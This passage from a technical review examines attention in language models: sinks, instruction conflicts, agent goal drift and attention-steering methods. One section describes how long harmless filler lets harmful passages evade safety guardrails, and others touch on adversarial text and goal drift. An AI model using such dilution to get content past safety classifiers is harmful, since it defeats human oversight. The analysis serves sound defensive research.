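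Their theorem puts an upper limit on how much a small change in one token's initial vector can affect another token's final vector. The limit is found by multiplying the attention weights along each path between the tokens and adding up the products. A sink lowers the limit because it leaves smaller weights between ordinary tokens. For simplicity, the theorem treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out mechanical competition, which works through changes in the scores.

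If the argument is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3.1 models on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
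| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

These figures are shares of heads with a sink. For the largest model, the table implies only that the first token receives more than 63% of attention on average across all heads, although the paper's introduction puts the figure at almost 80%. Gu and colleagues also found that the share of heads with a sink tends to fall on longer inputs. The share depends on the criterion for a sink as well. Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token gets the largest single weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models, but that weight need not be high.

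Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no attention sinks. Sinks became much more common with longer texts, while validation loss stayed about the same.

Both trends fit the over-mixing account, but they would also occur if sinks only served to turn heads off when they weren't needed. A larger model has room for specialised heads that are rarely needed, and a longer text has more positions where a given head isn't useful.

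In their more direct test, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they left out the beginning-of-sequence token. But in their own small models, leaving out a first token that had always been present in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma is damaged in the same way, its extra sensitivity is weak evidence of how an undamaged model without sinks would behave. The gated models described earlier work well with weak sinks. Models may still need to limit mixing, because gates limit it too, but sinks are only one way to do so.

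### What is left for content

Pei, Zhen and colleagues measured how much attention reaches the text a model is supposed to use (*FOCUSFT*, 2026). They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on conversations in which a model uses tools, then recorded where its response tokens attended, averaging over all 28 layers.

Under standard fine-tuning, the first five tokens (the attention sink) received 30.1% of the attention. The context received only 13.5%, made up of 7.0% for the system and user prompts and 6.5% for the results of tool calls. Under FocuSFT, the paper's proposed method, the context received 41.4% and the sink 0.06%. The context gained 27.9 points and the sink lost 30.0, so the share for all other tokens rose by only about 2 points.

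Before each training update, FocuSFT briefly trains a set of temporary weights on the current example, so that the model computes its main update with attention already focused on relevant content. It also lets context tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which removes the first token's advantage of being the only token visible to all others.

The two sets of percentages are hard to compare because they come from a single 4,096-token example and the two conditions allow different tokens to attend to each other. In use, the finished model reads from left to right as usual, and the percentages don't show how much attention the context gets then.

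The accuracy results also make it doubtful that the extra attention caused the improvement. Pei and colleagues tested each change separately on BABILong, which hides facts in long stories. At 4,000 tokens, standard fine-tuning scored 70.2%, two-way attention alone 65.4%, the temporary weights alone 82.4%, and both together 84.4%. They credit the two-way attention with removing the sink, but it lowered accuracy when used alone, and the temporary weights alone produced 12.2 points of the 14.2-point gain.

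### Why a weight is not an effect

The 30.1% of attention weight on the first five tokens is probably much larger than their share of the heads' output, because sink tokens usually have short value vectors. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector would correct for this, but it would not show the direction of the token's effect. Attention weights are always positive, but a head can copy something from an instruction that makes the model less likely to follow that instruction.

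Averaging attention weights over heads can also hide how strongly two instructions compete. Suppose that in a layer with 32 heads, one head gives instruction A a weight of 0.64 and instruction B a weight of 0.2, and the other heads give them none. The averages are 0.02 for A and 0.00625 for B. A second layer, where all 32 heads give A 0.02 and B 0.00625, has the same averages. In the first layer, raising B's score slightly takes weight from A at a rate of 0.128 per unit of score, all of it in one head. In the second layer, raising B's score in every head takes weight from A at a rate of only 0.004, summed over the 32 heads.

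Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, show that such averages are hard to relate to behaviour. They measured average attention at different distances in several small models, then tested whether the models could pick out one of four invented names from the preceding text.

| Model | Fall in average attention between 5 and 80 tokens | Correct name ranked first, at 80 tokens |
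|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

They conclude that the fall in attention doesn't predict retrieval, and cite the comparison between Llama and OPT as evidence. But their figures show the reverse, since the model whose attention falls more also retrieves less. This isn't good evidence that attention matters either, because the models also differ in size, depth and how they encode position.

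Comparing distances within one model supports their conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80, while its average attention at those distances fell. But the longer versions of the test also put more text between the names, which may have raised the success rate by making the names easier to tell apart.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises the early objections. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing high-weight tokens often had little effect, while removing low-weight tokens sometimes ruined the prediction.

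The first result is expected from a weighted average. If three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, putting all the attention on the middle one gives an output of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such findings don't fully rule out attention as an explanation. This seems right, because the actual weights could have helped produce the output even if other weights would have given the same one. Dangal and Shakya point out that most of this work was on models that classify text. In the text-generating models they tested, increasing attention to punctuation and common function words brought no overall improvement.

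The latest evidence is more favourable to attention, at least for retrieval. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced individual words in 576 prompts and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, all with at most 4 billion parameters. They then checked which summaries of the attention weights predicted those changes.

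A popular summary called attention rollout takes every route information could take from a token to the answer, multiplies the weights along each route and adds up the products. It did poorly because early tokens have far more routes, so it mostly ranked tokens by how early they came. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back.

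RIFT scores a token using only its best route, the one with the lowest total penalty. It averages the attention weights over heads and gives each step of a route a penalty. A jump from one token to another has a penalty of 2/w, where w is the average weight, so a weight of 0.5 gives 4 and a weight of 0.01 gives 200. Staying at the same token for a layer has a penalty between 1 and 2. Across nine sets of prompts, the rank correlation between RIFT's scores and the effects of replacing words was between 0.52 and 0.68. Each effect was the average of two different replacements, and Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that the best possible correlation with such averages would be 0.86 to 0.91. The effect of a single replacement had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.63 with RIFT's scores, and of 0.59 to 0.71 with the effect of a second replacement of the same word.

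Averaging over heads evidently doesn't ruin predictions when one strong connection carries the answer. For the word containing the answer, the best route was a single jump in at least 94% of prompts. The strongest single weight between a word and the answer position predicted effects only somewhat worse than RIFT did.

However, these tasks suit attention unusually well because the answer is a single letter or word that attention heads can copy from the text. Much of the correlation comes from separating the relevant words from the rest. Among the other words in the synthetic tasks, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Jin and colleagues also scored the size of each effect without its direction. When they included direction, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.47. Following an instruction to be cautious doesn't involve copying the word "cautious", so a method that finds the source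 of a copied answer may not find the instruction that shaped a reply.

### Two instructions seen through attention weights

None of these studies measured how a model divides its attention between two conflicting instructions, but such measurements could put an upper bound on mechanical competition. If the first token holds 0.8 of a head's attention, instructions A and B share at most 0.2. The rate at which one loses weight as the other's score rises, w_A × w_B, then can't exceed 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Without an attention sink, it could reach 0.25. If no head gives both instructions much weight, a small change in one instruction's score can't have a large direct effect on the other's weight.

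In Llama 3.1 405B, about 3,500 heads gave the first token no more than 0.8 of their attention on average. These heads have the most room for competition, so they are the ones to examine. A researcher would have to identify them using the conversation being studied, because heads switch on and off depending on the text.

If the attention weight on instruction B is higher in conversations where the model follows B, the extra attention may have made the model follow it. Alternatively, computation in an earlier layer may have already determined that the model would follow B and raised B's score. Following B may also increase attention to it. For example, once a model has begun a reply in French, its queries may match an instruction to write in French more closely. Recording attention before the first word of the reply rules out this last explanation, but not the other two.

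## Experiments that change the prompt

Rewriting the prompt changes the cause directly, so a resulting change in attention can't just be a by-product of what the model was already going to do. But adding text to a prompt puts more tokens into every softmax, makes the input longer, and may also move the original instruction further from the answer or contradict it. Any of these could weaken the instruction's effect, but only the first is attention competition.

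### Harmful passages in harmless text

Developers often use a second model, called a guardrail, to label a language model's inputs and outputs safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails on harmful passages placed inside harmless text, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. The passages came from 17 safety benchmarks. The harmless text came from English Wikipedia, and the researchers discarded any chunk of it that at least one of a panel of guardrails labelled unsafe. In a control set, they repeated the harmful passage to fill the whole text, so the length grew but the harmful share stayed the same.

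| | Passage in filler | Passage repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at 256 words | 76.0% | 85.4% |
| Detected at 32,768 words | 25.1% | 67.5% |
| Fall in percentage points | 50.9 | 17.9 |
| Fall in log-odds | 2.25 | 1.04 |

(The averages for filler leave out the two loose settings.)

Length hurts performance even without filler, perhaps because the longest texts strain the models' context windows or their handling of position. If this effect is the same in both sets, it accounts for 35% of the fall measured in percentage points and 46% of the fall measured in log-odds. Chen and colleagues call dilution the dominant cause, which is clearly true in percentage points but only narrowly true in log-odds.

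The drop in detection varied widely between guardrails. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. Length had little effect on results for harmless texts, and the share correctly labelled safe fell by an average of 1.3 points. This means the guardrails mostly began to miss harmful texts, rather than becoming less reliable on all texts.

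The filler contains no requests and no argument that the passage is harmless. The guardrail's verdict still changes, even though it has only one goal. A safety judgement that fails in a long conversation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that another goal overrode it. The comparison with diluted instructions is imperfect, because the diluted text here is the evidence the guardrail has to find. The guardrail's instructions are in a template around that text, and the template kept most of its attention.

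### Following the attention

In six of the guardrails, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the last input token, where the model computes its verdict, averaged over all heads and layers. The harmful passage's share of this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. The filler's share rose, and the template's fell slightly in most models.

Normalisation alone can produce this pattern. Under the ratio rule, a larger denominator shrinks the passage's weight and the template's weight in the same proportion within one head, but their averages over several heads can shrink by different proportions. Suppose one head gives 0.98 of its attention to a sink in the template and 0.02 to filler, while another splits its attention equally between the passage and the filler. If the filler's unnormalised weight grows sevenfold in both heads, the passage's average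 share falls by a factor of four, from 0.25 to 0.0625, while the template's falls only from 0.49 to 0.44.

A test within individual heads would be more decisive. Chen and colleagues rank heads by how much attention they give each token of the passage relative to each token of filler. Adding more filler of the same kind increases the sum that softmax divides by, but all tokens share that sum, so this alone does not change the ratio. In the heads they selected, the ratio stayed far above one at every length, but it could still have been either constant or falling.

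The output logits changed along with attention. With filler, the logit lead of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six guardrails, and in several, "safe" often had the higher logit. With repeated passages, the lead showed no general decline. Across the 48 combinations of guardrail and length, the researchers correlated attention to the passage, this lead and the detection rate, then repeated this after removing the trend with length.

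| | Raw correlation | After removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and output logits | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Output logits and detection | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and detection | 0.73 | 0.56 |

If attention affected detection only through the output logits, the last partial correlation should be about 0.65 × 0.83 = 0.54, and it is 0.56. But a third factor that improved both attention and the output logits, such as a better-trained guardrail, could give the same result. The output logits are also almost automatically linked to detection, because the larger one normally determines the verdict. Chen and colleagues claim only "mediation consistency", not proof of causation, which seems right given that the 48 data points come from six models.

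Their interventions go further. On texts of about 8,000 words and more, the six guardrails detected 47.8% of the harmful passages. When the researchers let them see only the passage and the template, detection rose to 70.2%. When they showed an equal amount of filler instead of the passage, it fell to 24.0%. The recovery therefore depended on the passage and didn't come from shortening the input. (The 24.0% is worth noticing too, because these guardrails were calling a text unsafe with the harmful part hidden.)

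Hiding the filler doesn't isolate attention competition, though, because it also removes whatever the filler's value vectors added to the output. Harmless filler may well push a guardrail towards "safe" through those vectors. That wouldn't be a conflict between goals either, but it would be a different mechanism from a loss of attention weight.

Boosting attention to the passage provides the most specific evidence. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to the passage than to the filler. In these heads, they multiplied the last token's attention weights on the passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled all its weights to sum to one. This is equivalent to adding log 2, log 4 or log 8 to the passage's attention scores before the softmax. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points, respectively. The same boosts in an equal number of random heads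 lowered detection by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

This is good evidence that attention to the passage affects the verdict, since the boost changed nothing else directly. The random-head control rules out the possibility that disturbing any set of heads helps, but it is weaker than it looks because it moves much less attention. In LlamaGuard3's selected heads, the passage received an average weight of 0.094 in the longest texts, and an eightfold boost would raise a weight of that size to 0.45. In a head that gives the passage a weight of 0.002, the same boost would raise it to only 0.016. Boosting a stretch of filler in the selected heads would be a more closely matched control.

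The largest boost recovered only 6.4 of the 22.4 points gained by hiding the filler. The rest could come from other heads, information already gathered at earlier tokens, or the filler's own contribution.

Guardrails are language models trained further to classify text, so Chen and colleagues could compare each one with its base model. Largely the same heads attended to harmful passages before and after that training. But in the longest texts, the heads that attended most to the harmful passage gave it 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention in the guardrails as in their base models. Training had evidently made the attention scores more sensitive to harmful content. Filler still reduced the passage's weight by adding to the softmax's shared sum, but the passage's starting advantage reflected its content.

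Detection was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the passage than when it was random. Competition alone would make detection lower with related filler if related text attracts more attention, as similar distractors did in *The First Drop of Ink*. Chen and colleagues suggest that related filler keeps the subject of the risk active in the model. Detection also fell with other kinds of filler, by 41.3 points for conversations, 34.7 for code and 33.0 for Chinese text.

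Detection also depended on the passage's position. Guardrails detected passages at either end of a prompt more often than passages in the middle, by 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at about 16,000. For a given prompt length, the last token can attend to the same number of tokens wherever the passage is, so the number of competing tokens can't explain this gap. Position could still change the attention scores.

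Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies that require no further training. One splits the text into chunks and labels the whole text unsafe if any chunk is. The other sharpens the softmax in selected heads, without using the passage's location. The F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, rose from an average of 64.9 across the six guardrails to 82.0 with chunking and 76.4 with sharpening.

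Part of chunking's effect comes from giving the guardrail many chances to raise an alarm, rather than from reducing dilution. False alarms rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking. If a text is split into 256 independent chunks, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chunk would cause 23% of harmless texts to be flagged.

### Long prompts and growing lists of instructions

Adding instructions to a prompt usually introduces both competition for attention and conflict in content. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a case from an interview-coaching product built on Anthropic's Claude. The test question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

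Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials of a verification run using a ten-line system prompt with instructions to work through the situation, task, action and result. When the same four steps were part of the product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo proposes that the instructions compete for attention, but leaves testing this to future work. Arithmetically, the idea is plausible. If every line received equal attention, lengthening the prompt from 10 lines to 60 would cut the four steps' share from 40% to 6.7%. Their attention scores would have to rise by about 2.2 relative to those of the other lines to restore the original share.

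However, Jo's own explanation relies more on conflict. The long prompt contains the instruction "Lead with specifics", which Jo reads as telling the model to answer before reasoning. In a separate manual test, one reply began with "Short answer: Walk.", went through the four steps, reached the conclusion that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. The four steps clearly had enough influence for the model to carry them out, but they came too late to change the reply's opening.

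That reply is not typical of the main experiment. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be there, so the problem can't just be that the model gave its conclusion before reasoning correctly. The long prompt also asks for answers of 30 to 60 words and casts the model as a job candidate, and either could disrupt the reasoning. The difference between the two profiles suggests that the number of lines isn't the whole explanation.

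Two further prompts would help distinguish competition from conflict. The first would add 50 neutral lines to the short prompt, increasing competition without adding a conflict. Deleting "Lead with specifics" from the long prompt would give the second, which removes the suspected conflict but barely changes the competition.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) increased the number of instructions more systematically. It paired 538 questions with two to ten instructions that a program could check, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word, and excluded combinations that were impossible to satisfy. Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of the instructions when there were two and 66% when there were ten. Mixtral-8x7B followed 56% and 39%.

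Elder and colleagues attribute part of the decline to "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that are hard but not impossible to follow together. To measure them, they gave the model two instructions at a time and counted responses that broke at least one. Each question's conflict score is the total of these failures over all ordered pairs, divided by the number of instructions.

| Instructions | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
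|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Divided by each instruction's number of partners | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The score rises with the length of the list because the formula adds up an instruction's pairings with all the others. An instruction has one partner in a list of two and nine in a list of ten, and dividing the score by the number of partners removes the increase. The rising score has been taken as part of the reason models follow a smaller share of longer lists, but the average pair is no harder in a long list. A longer list has more pairs, and it also has more tokens competing for attention.

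Failing a pair doesn't necessarily indicate a conflict either. If a model follows each of two unrelated instructions 88% of the time, independently, it will break at least one of them 23% of the time. That is close to the observed 24%, so most of the average score could come from instructions that are difficult on their own. Testing each instruction alone would show how much the pairing adds to the failure rate.

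At a given list length, models tend to follow a smaller share of the instructions when the conflict score is higher, but this relationship is weaker for longer lists. After the model revised its answer, the correlation between the score and the share of instructions followed was −0.79 for two instructions and −0.37 for ten. The strong correlation for two instructions is unsurprising because the score is based on failures to follow that same pair. The correlation for ten corresponds to about 14% of the variation in the share followed. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that the number of instructions may have a separate effect. They found no consistent effect of position.

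A better design would keep the number of instructions and the prompt length fixed while varying how many of the instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) did this on a small scale. With eight instructions in every prompt, it increased the number of conflicting groups from one to three and measured how often the model carried out one of the options in each group. This rate fell by 4.0 points in Qwen 3 models, 1.0 in Qwen 3.5 and 8.8 in gpt-oss. All three intervals include zero, but they are wide because the experiment used only ten sets of instructions. The interval for gpt-oss runs from −18.3 to +0.6, so conflict may still reduce this rate substantially.

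Increasing the number of instructions from two to 12, with one conflict present, raised the share by 9.6 points in Qwen 3, lowered it by 17.6 in Qwen 3.5 and raised it by 1.4 in gpt-oss. The drop in Qwen 3.5 came mostly from one 12-line layout, and the share recovered when those lines contained six conflicts instead of one. These results don't fit well with a general penalty for each added instruction.

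### The same words in another place

In their main experiments, Laddha and colleagues varied how an instruction reaches the model while keeping its wording fixed. They wrote 1,080 scenarios with up to five incompatible instructions each, such as five ways of capitalising the field names in a data file. They tested 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, and ran the Qwen models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations. The percentages below count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

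The first of two conflicting lines won in 72% to 95% of replies when both were in the same message, but in 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. The words are the same and the number of tokens hardly changes, so a simple count of competitors can't explain the difference. Message boundaries could affect attention scores, but they could also affect how a model interprets the second line, which may read more like a correction when it has its own message.

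The researchers then separated an instruction's role from its position by putting an operator's policy first, either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message. (Gpt-oss uses a developer message in place of the system message.) This design largely avoids a problem in the comparison by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, where changing an instruction's source also changed its position.

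In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 configurations followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was in a user message, by 6 to 49 points. This reverses the usual hierarchy, but the message's role may not be the cause. The chat formats put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so a policy in that message is next to them, while a policy in a user message comes after them. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, none of the 26 configurations showed the drop. On those tasks, the two gpt-oss models followed the policy 11 to 14 points more often when it was in the developer message.

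The formatting result is the clearer evidence that role matters when wording and order are held fixed. It also fits the training of gpt-oss, which OpenAI taught to rank developer instructions above user instructions. When the policy came first and a conflicting line came later, the gpt-oss models followed the policy in 63% and 76% of replies, compared with 6% to 17% for Qwen 3 and 12% to 42% for Qwen 3.5. The models also differ in size, chat format and many other ways, so training on this ranking is only one possible reason for the gap.

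A fixed number of tokens sharing a fixed total of attention weight cannot by itself explain an effect of role. The model must also treat the same words differently because of the role markers around them. It could still do this through attention scores, if the keys of the policy's tokens carry information about the role marker before them.

### Priorities written into the prompt

A stated priority is a more direct test, because the experimenter can change it by changing a number. Laddha and colleagues tagged two conflicting instructions with priorities from 1 to 6 and told the model that the lower number wins. The smallest Qwen models without written reasoning followed this rule about half the time, as they would by chance. Qwen3.5-122B followed it in 75.7% of replies without reasoning and 95.4% with it, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 98.5% with reasoning. (If replies that followed neither instruction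 count as failures, that last figure falls to 87.1%.)

Changing a digit changes the outcome but leaves the number of competing tokens almost the same. Under the definition of arbitration used here, this is the strongest evidence for it among the prompt experiments, at least for models that follow the rule reliably. One of the reasoning traces includes a comparison of the two numbers and a conclusion about which instruction takes precedence. Such a trace is easier to interpret than an attention pattern, although the written comparison may not be the computation that determined the answer.

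Each digit might raise its instruction's attention score by a fixed amount, without any comparison between digits. Luce's choice axiom gives a way to check this. If the scores are fixed, the odds of priority 1 beating priority 3 equal the odds of 1 beating 2 multiplied by the odds of 2 beating 3.

Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning followed the rule in 86.4% of replies when the priorities were one step apart, which is odds of about 6.3 to 1. If the priorities acted as fixed, evenly spaced scores, two steps should give odds of about 40 to 1, or 97.6%. The observed figure was 86.6%, and five steps gave only 91.3%. A model that usually applies the rule but sometimes ignores it, regardless of the gap, would produce similar figures. The averages pool many scenarios, and strong preferences for particular answers in some of them could also flatten the trend. The results therefore don't decisively rule out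 fixed scores, but they do make fixed scores a poor explanation on their own.

Laddha and colleagues applied Luce's axiom to unlabelled conflicts too. They estimated the strength of each source and position from pairs of instructions, then used those estimates to predict which of three or five instructions would win. Source strengths improved the predictions in 15 of the 26 configurations. Knowing whether an instruction came before or after the task improved them in all 26, so an instruction's influence depends on both its source and the surrounding layout. These results describe whole replies, which depend on many heads and layers, rather than any single softmax.

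When two tokens have the same content, a head's output includes that content weighted by the sum of their attention weights. The forecast similarly added the chances of instructions that asked for the same thing. The side with more instructions won about as often as forecast, with differences between −2.7 and +6.9 points. If a model treated agreement as additional authority, that side should win more often than forecast. It did in thirteen configurations, but by modest amounts.

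Replies rarely reveal that a model's instructions conflict. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the problem or hedged. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models directly whether a set of instructions contained a conflict, and many could tell. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 87.3% on this test, but when its task was simply to respond, it alerted the user in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o answered without a warning in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts.

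A reply that doesn't mention the conflict is weak evidence that the model failed to represent it. Detecting a conflict when asked is also weak evidence that the model detects it when simply answering a prompt, because the request directs computation towards the comparison. Neither measurement can replace a test that changes the conflict while keeping the competing text matched.

### Agents that drift from their goals

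Long-running agents face all of these problems together. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, and those actions and their results accumulate in its prompt. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how far such agents depart from the goal in their instructions. They looked for drift when the environment presented competing goals and after the agent had pursued another goal as a means to an end.

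Every agent tested drifted to some extent, though agents differed greatly in how well they kept to the goal. Drift was stronger under adversarial pressure and when the agent had to adapt over a long period. Follow-up experiments suggest that this happens because agents become more prone to repeat patterns in their context as it grows, rather than because the opening instruction's share of attention shrinks.

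Varying the irrelevant text in a prompt can help distinguish dilution from pattern-matching. If dilution causes the drift, any text that receives the same attention should cause the same drift, whether or not it contains actions. If the agent is continuing a pattern, a record of actions taken for the old goal should cause more drift than a neutral passage that receives as much attention. Changing those actions to ones that serve the instructed goal should also reduce the drift, even though the prompt is just as long.

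Evidence of pattern-matching wouldn't show that an agent arbitrates between goals either. An agent could keep buying one kind of stock because its last 100 actions were purchases of that kind, without representing two goals or deciding between them. Attention heads could produce this behavior by finding similar situations earlier in the record and copying what followed.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that credits Arike's public code, uses the term "contextual pressure" for anything in the context that can undermine an agent's goals. This might be an argument for another goal, a run of earlier actions or simply a large amount of text. An experiment has to vary these separately before drift counts as evidence that one goal has overridden another.

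## Experiments that change attention scores directly

Attention steering leaves the prompt unchanged, which avoids the side effects of rewriting it. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a constant to the attention scores of chosen tokens. This multiplies their unnormalised weights and reduces the attention given to all other tokens.

Some methods instead multiply the attention weights and rescale them, as Chen and colleagues did with their guardrails. This is equivalent to adding to the scores before the softmax, as Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also note in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. The methods below therefore differ only in which heads they change and how large a boost they apply.

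### Three rules for boosting an instruction

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, an early method. In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every token outside the chosen text by 0.01 and then rescales the weights, which is equivalent to multiplying the chosen text's unnormalised weight by 100. To select the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each head alone on up to 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked highly on all of them. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

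One test used contradictory facts. A prompt might state that someone was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player, then ask for the person's sport. Without steering, Meta's LLaMA-7B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 58.5% of cases. Boosting attention to the new fact raised this to 99.6%, while putting asterisks around it in the prompt didn't help (57.7%). Attention can therefore determine which of two incompatible statements a model uses. But the prompt already stated which fact was current, so when the unsteered model favored the old answer, it had failed to use information it was given, and no second goal was involved.

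In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how instructions lose their effect over a conversation. They had two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talk to each other for eight rounds. Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the system prompt's share of attention dropped sharply between turns but stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply. If every token received equal attention, the share would fall steadily with each new token, whoever wrote it, so the growing number of tokens can't fully explain the drop.

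Li and colleagues describe the link between fading attention and fading compliance as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases attention to the system prompt during generation. They report that it balanced stability and performance better than repeating the system prompt or contrasting the model's predictions with and without that prompt.

Later methods drop the search for suitable heads. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, describe SpotLight, which works in every head and layer and sets a target t for the instruction's share of attention. If the current share p is below the target, SpotLight adds log(t/p) to the scores of the instruction's tokens. The boost also increases the denominator, so the new share is

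t / (1 + t − p)

With a target of 0.1 and a current share of 0.02, the new share is 0.093. SpotLight therefore brings the share close to its minimum but does not guarantee it. InstABoost, which Guardieiro and colleagues derive from their theory of competing rules, adds the same constant B in every head and layer, regardless of the current share.

The table shows the instruction's new share under each rule. The figure in brackets is the fraction of its own weight that each other token loses.

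| Instruction's share before | PASTA, in a selected head | SpotLight, target 0.1 | InstABoost, exp(B) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 (9%) | 0.091 (9%) | 0.005 (0.4%) |
| 0.02 | 0.671 (66%) | 0.093 (7%) | 0.093 (7%) |
| 0.25 | 0.971 (96%) | 0.250 (0%) | 0.625 (50%) |

These losses probably explain why the first two methods had opposite results when they steered every head. Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head with PASTA made LLaMA-7B worse at a formatting task than no steering, while Venkateswaran and Contractor got their best results with SpotLight by steering every head. PASTA can remove up to 99% of the other tokens' weight in a head, but SpotLight with a target of 0.1 never removes more than 9%.

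Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. On prompts with one to three checkable instructions, the share on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points with SpotLight. On HotpotQA, they boosted attention to the two facts needed to answer each question, which raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2 to 6 points. The other paragraphs in the HotpotQA prompts were distractors, not rival instructions, so boosting attention can help even when no goals conflict.

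*The Safety Operator* (2026) lists newer variants, including SEKA, which edits the key vectors, and Directer, which adjusts attention step by step based on each layer's sensitivity. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) adds InstABoost's constant to the image tokens that show a particular vehicle.

### Instruction following as competition between rules

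InstABoost's theory uses an idealised reasoner from an earlier framework, Logicbreaks. The reasoner keeps a list of facts, each with a value of 1 if true and 0 if false. Each rule that applies adds its conclusion to the list, multiplied by the rule's attention weight and a fixed scale μ. A fact then counts as true if its total is at least 2/3 and false if its total is at most 1/3.

Suppose m = 2 instruction rules and k = 8 competing rules apply. Without a boost, each has a weight of 1/10. Setting μ to 10 makes each rule contribute 1. To erase a fact that is already true, a competing rule has to lower the fact's value from 1 to 1/3, so it needs a strength of 0.67.

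Boosting the instruction rules with e^B = 5 raises the softmax denominator from 10 to 2 × 5 + 8 = 18, so each competing rule's weight falls to 1/18. A competing rule of strength 1 now contributes 10/18, or 0.56, so erasing the fact takes a strength of 1.2, which is 1.8 times as much as before. This matches the factor given earlier, (m·e^B + k)/(m + k), which is the new denominator divided by the old one. The strength a competing rule needs to make a false fact true rises by the same factor. The strength needed to stop an instruction rule from establishing its conclusion rises more, from 0.67 to 4.4, because the boost also strengthens that rule.

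The protection weakens as the number of competing rules grows. With 98 of them instead of 8, the factor is only 108/100, or 1.08. Guardieiro and colleagues point out that k grows with every step the idealised model takes, so a long output can weaken the protection even if the user adds no rules.

The larger denominator can also suppress useful information. Suppose one of the eight competing rules is harmless and supplies a detail of the user's request that the answer needs. The boost reduces its contribution from 1 to 0.56, below the 2/3 needed to count as true, so the detail is lost. The detail is kept only if e^B is at most 3.5. A hostile rule would lose the same share of its attention.

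Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a network trained to solve synthetic logic problems. They added text designed to make the network forget a fact or ignore a rule, and repeated that text until it worked. A larger B required more repetitions. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5. This supports the theory in the setting it was built for, but the result may not carry over to natural language, which isn't divided into rules that either apply or don't.

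### The comparison on 15 tasks

Guardieiro and colleagues then compared the three methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each task included a written instruction, such as to answer as if feeling sad or seeking power. The table shows the average percentage of successful replies.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Instruction without a boost | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
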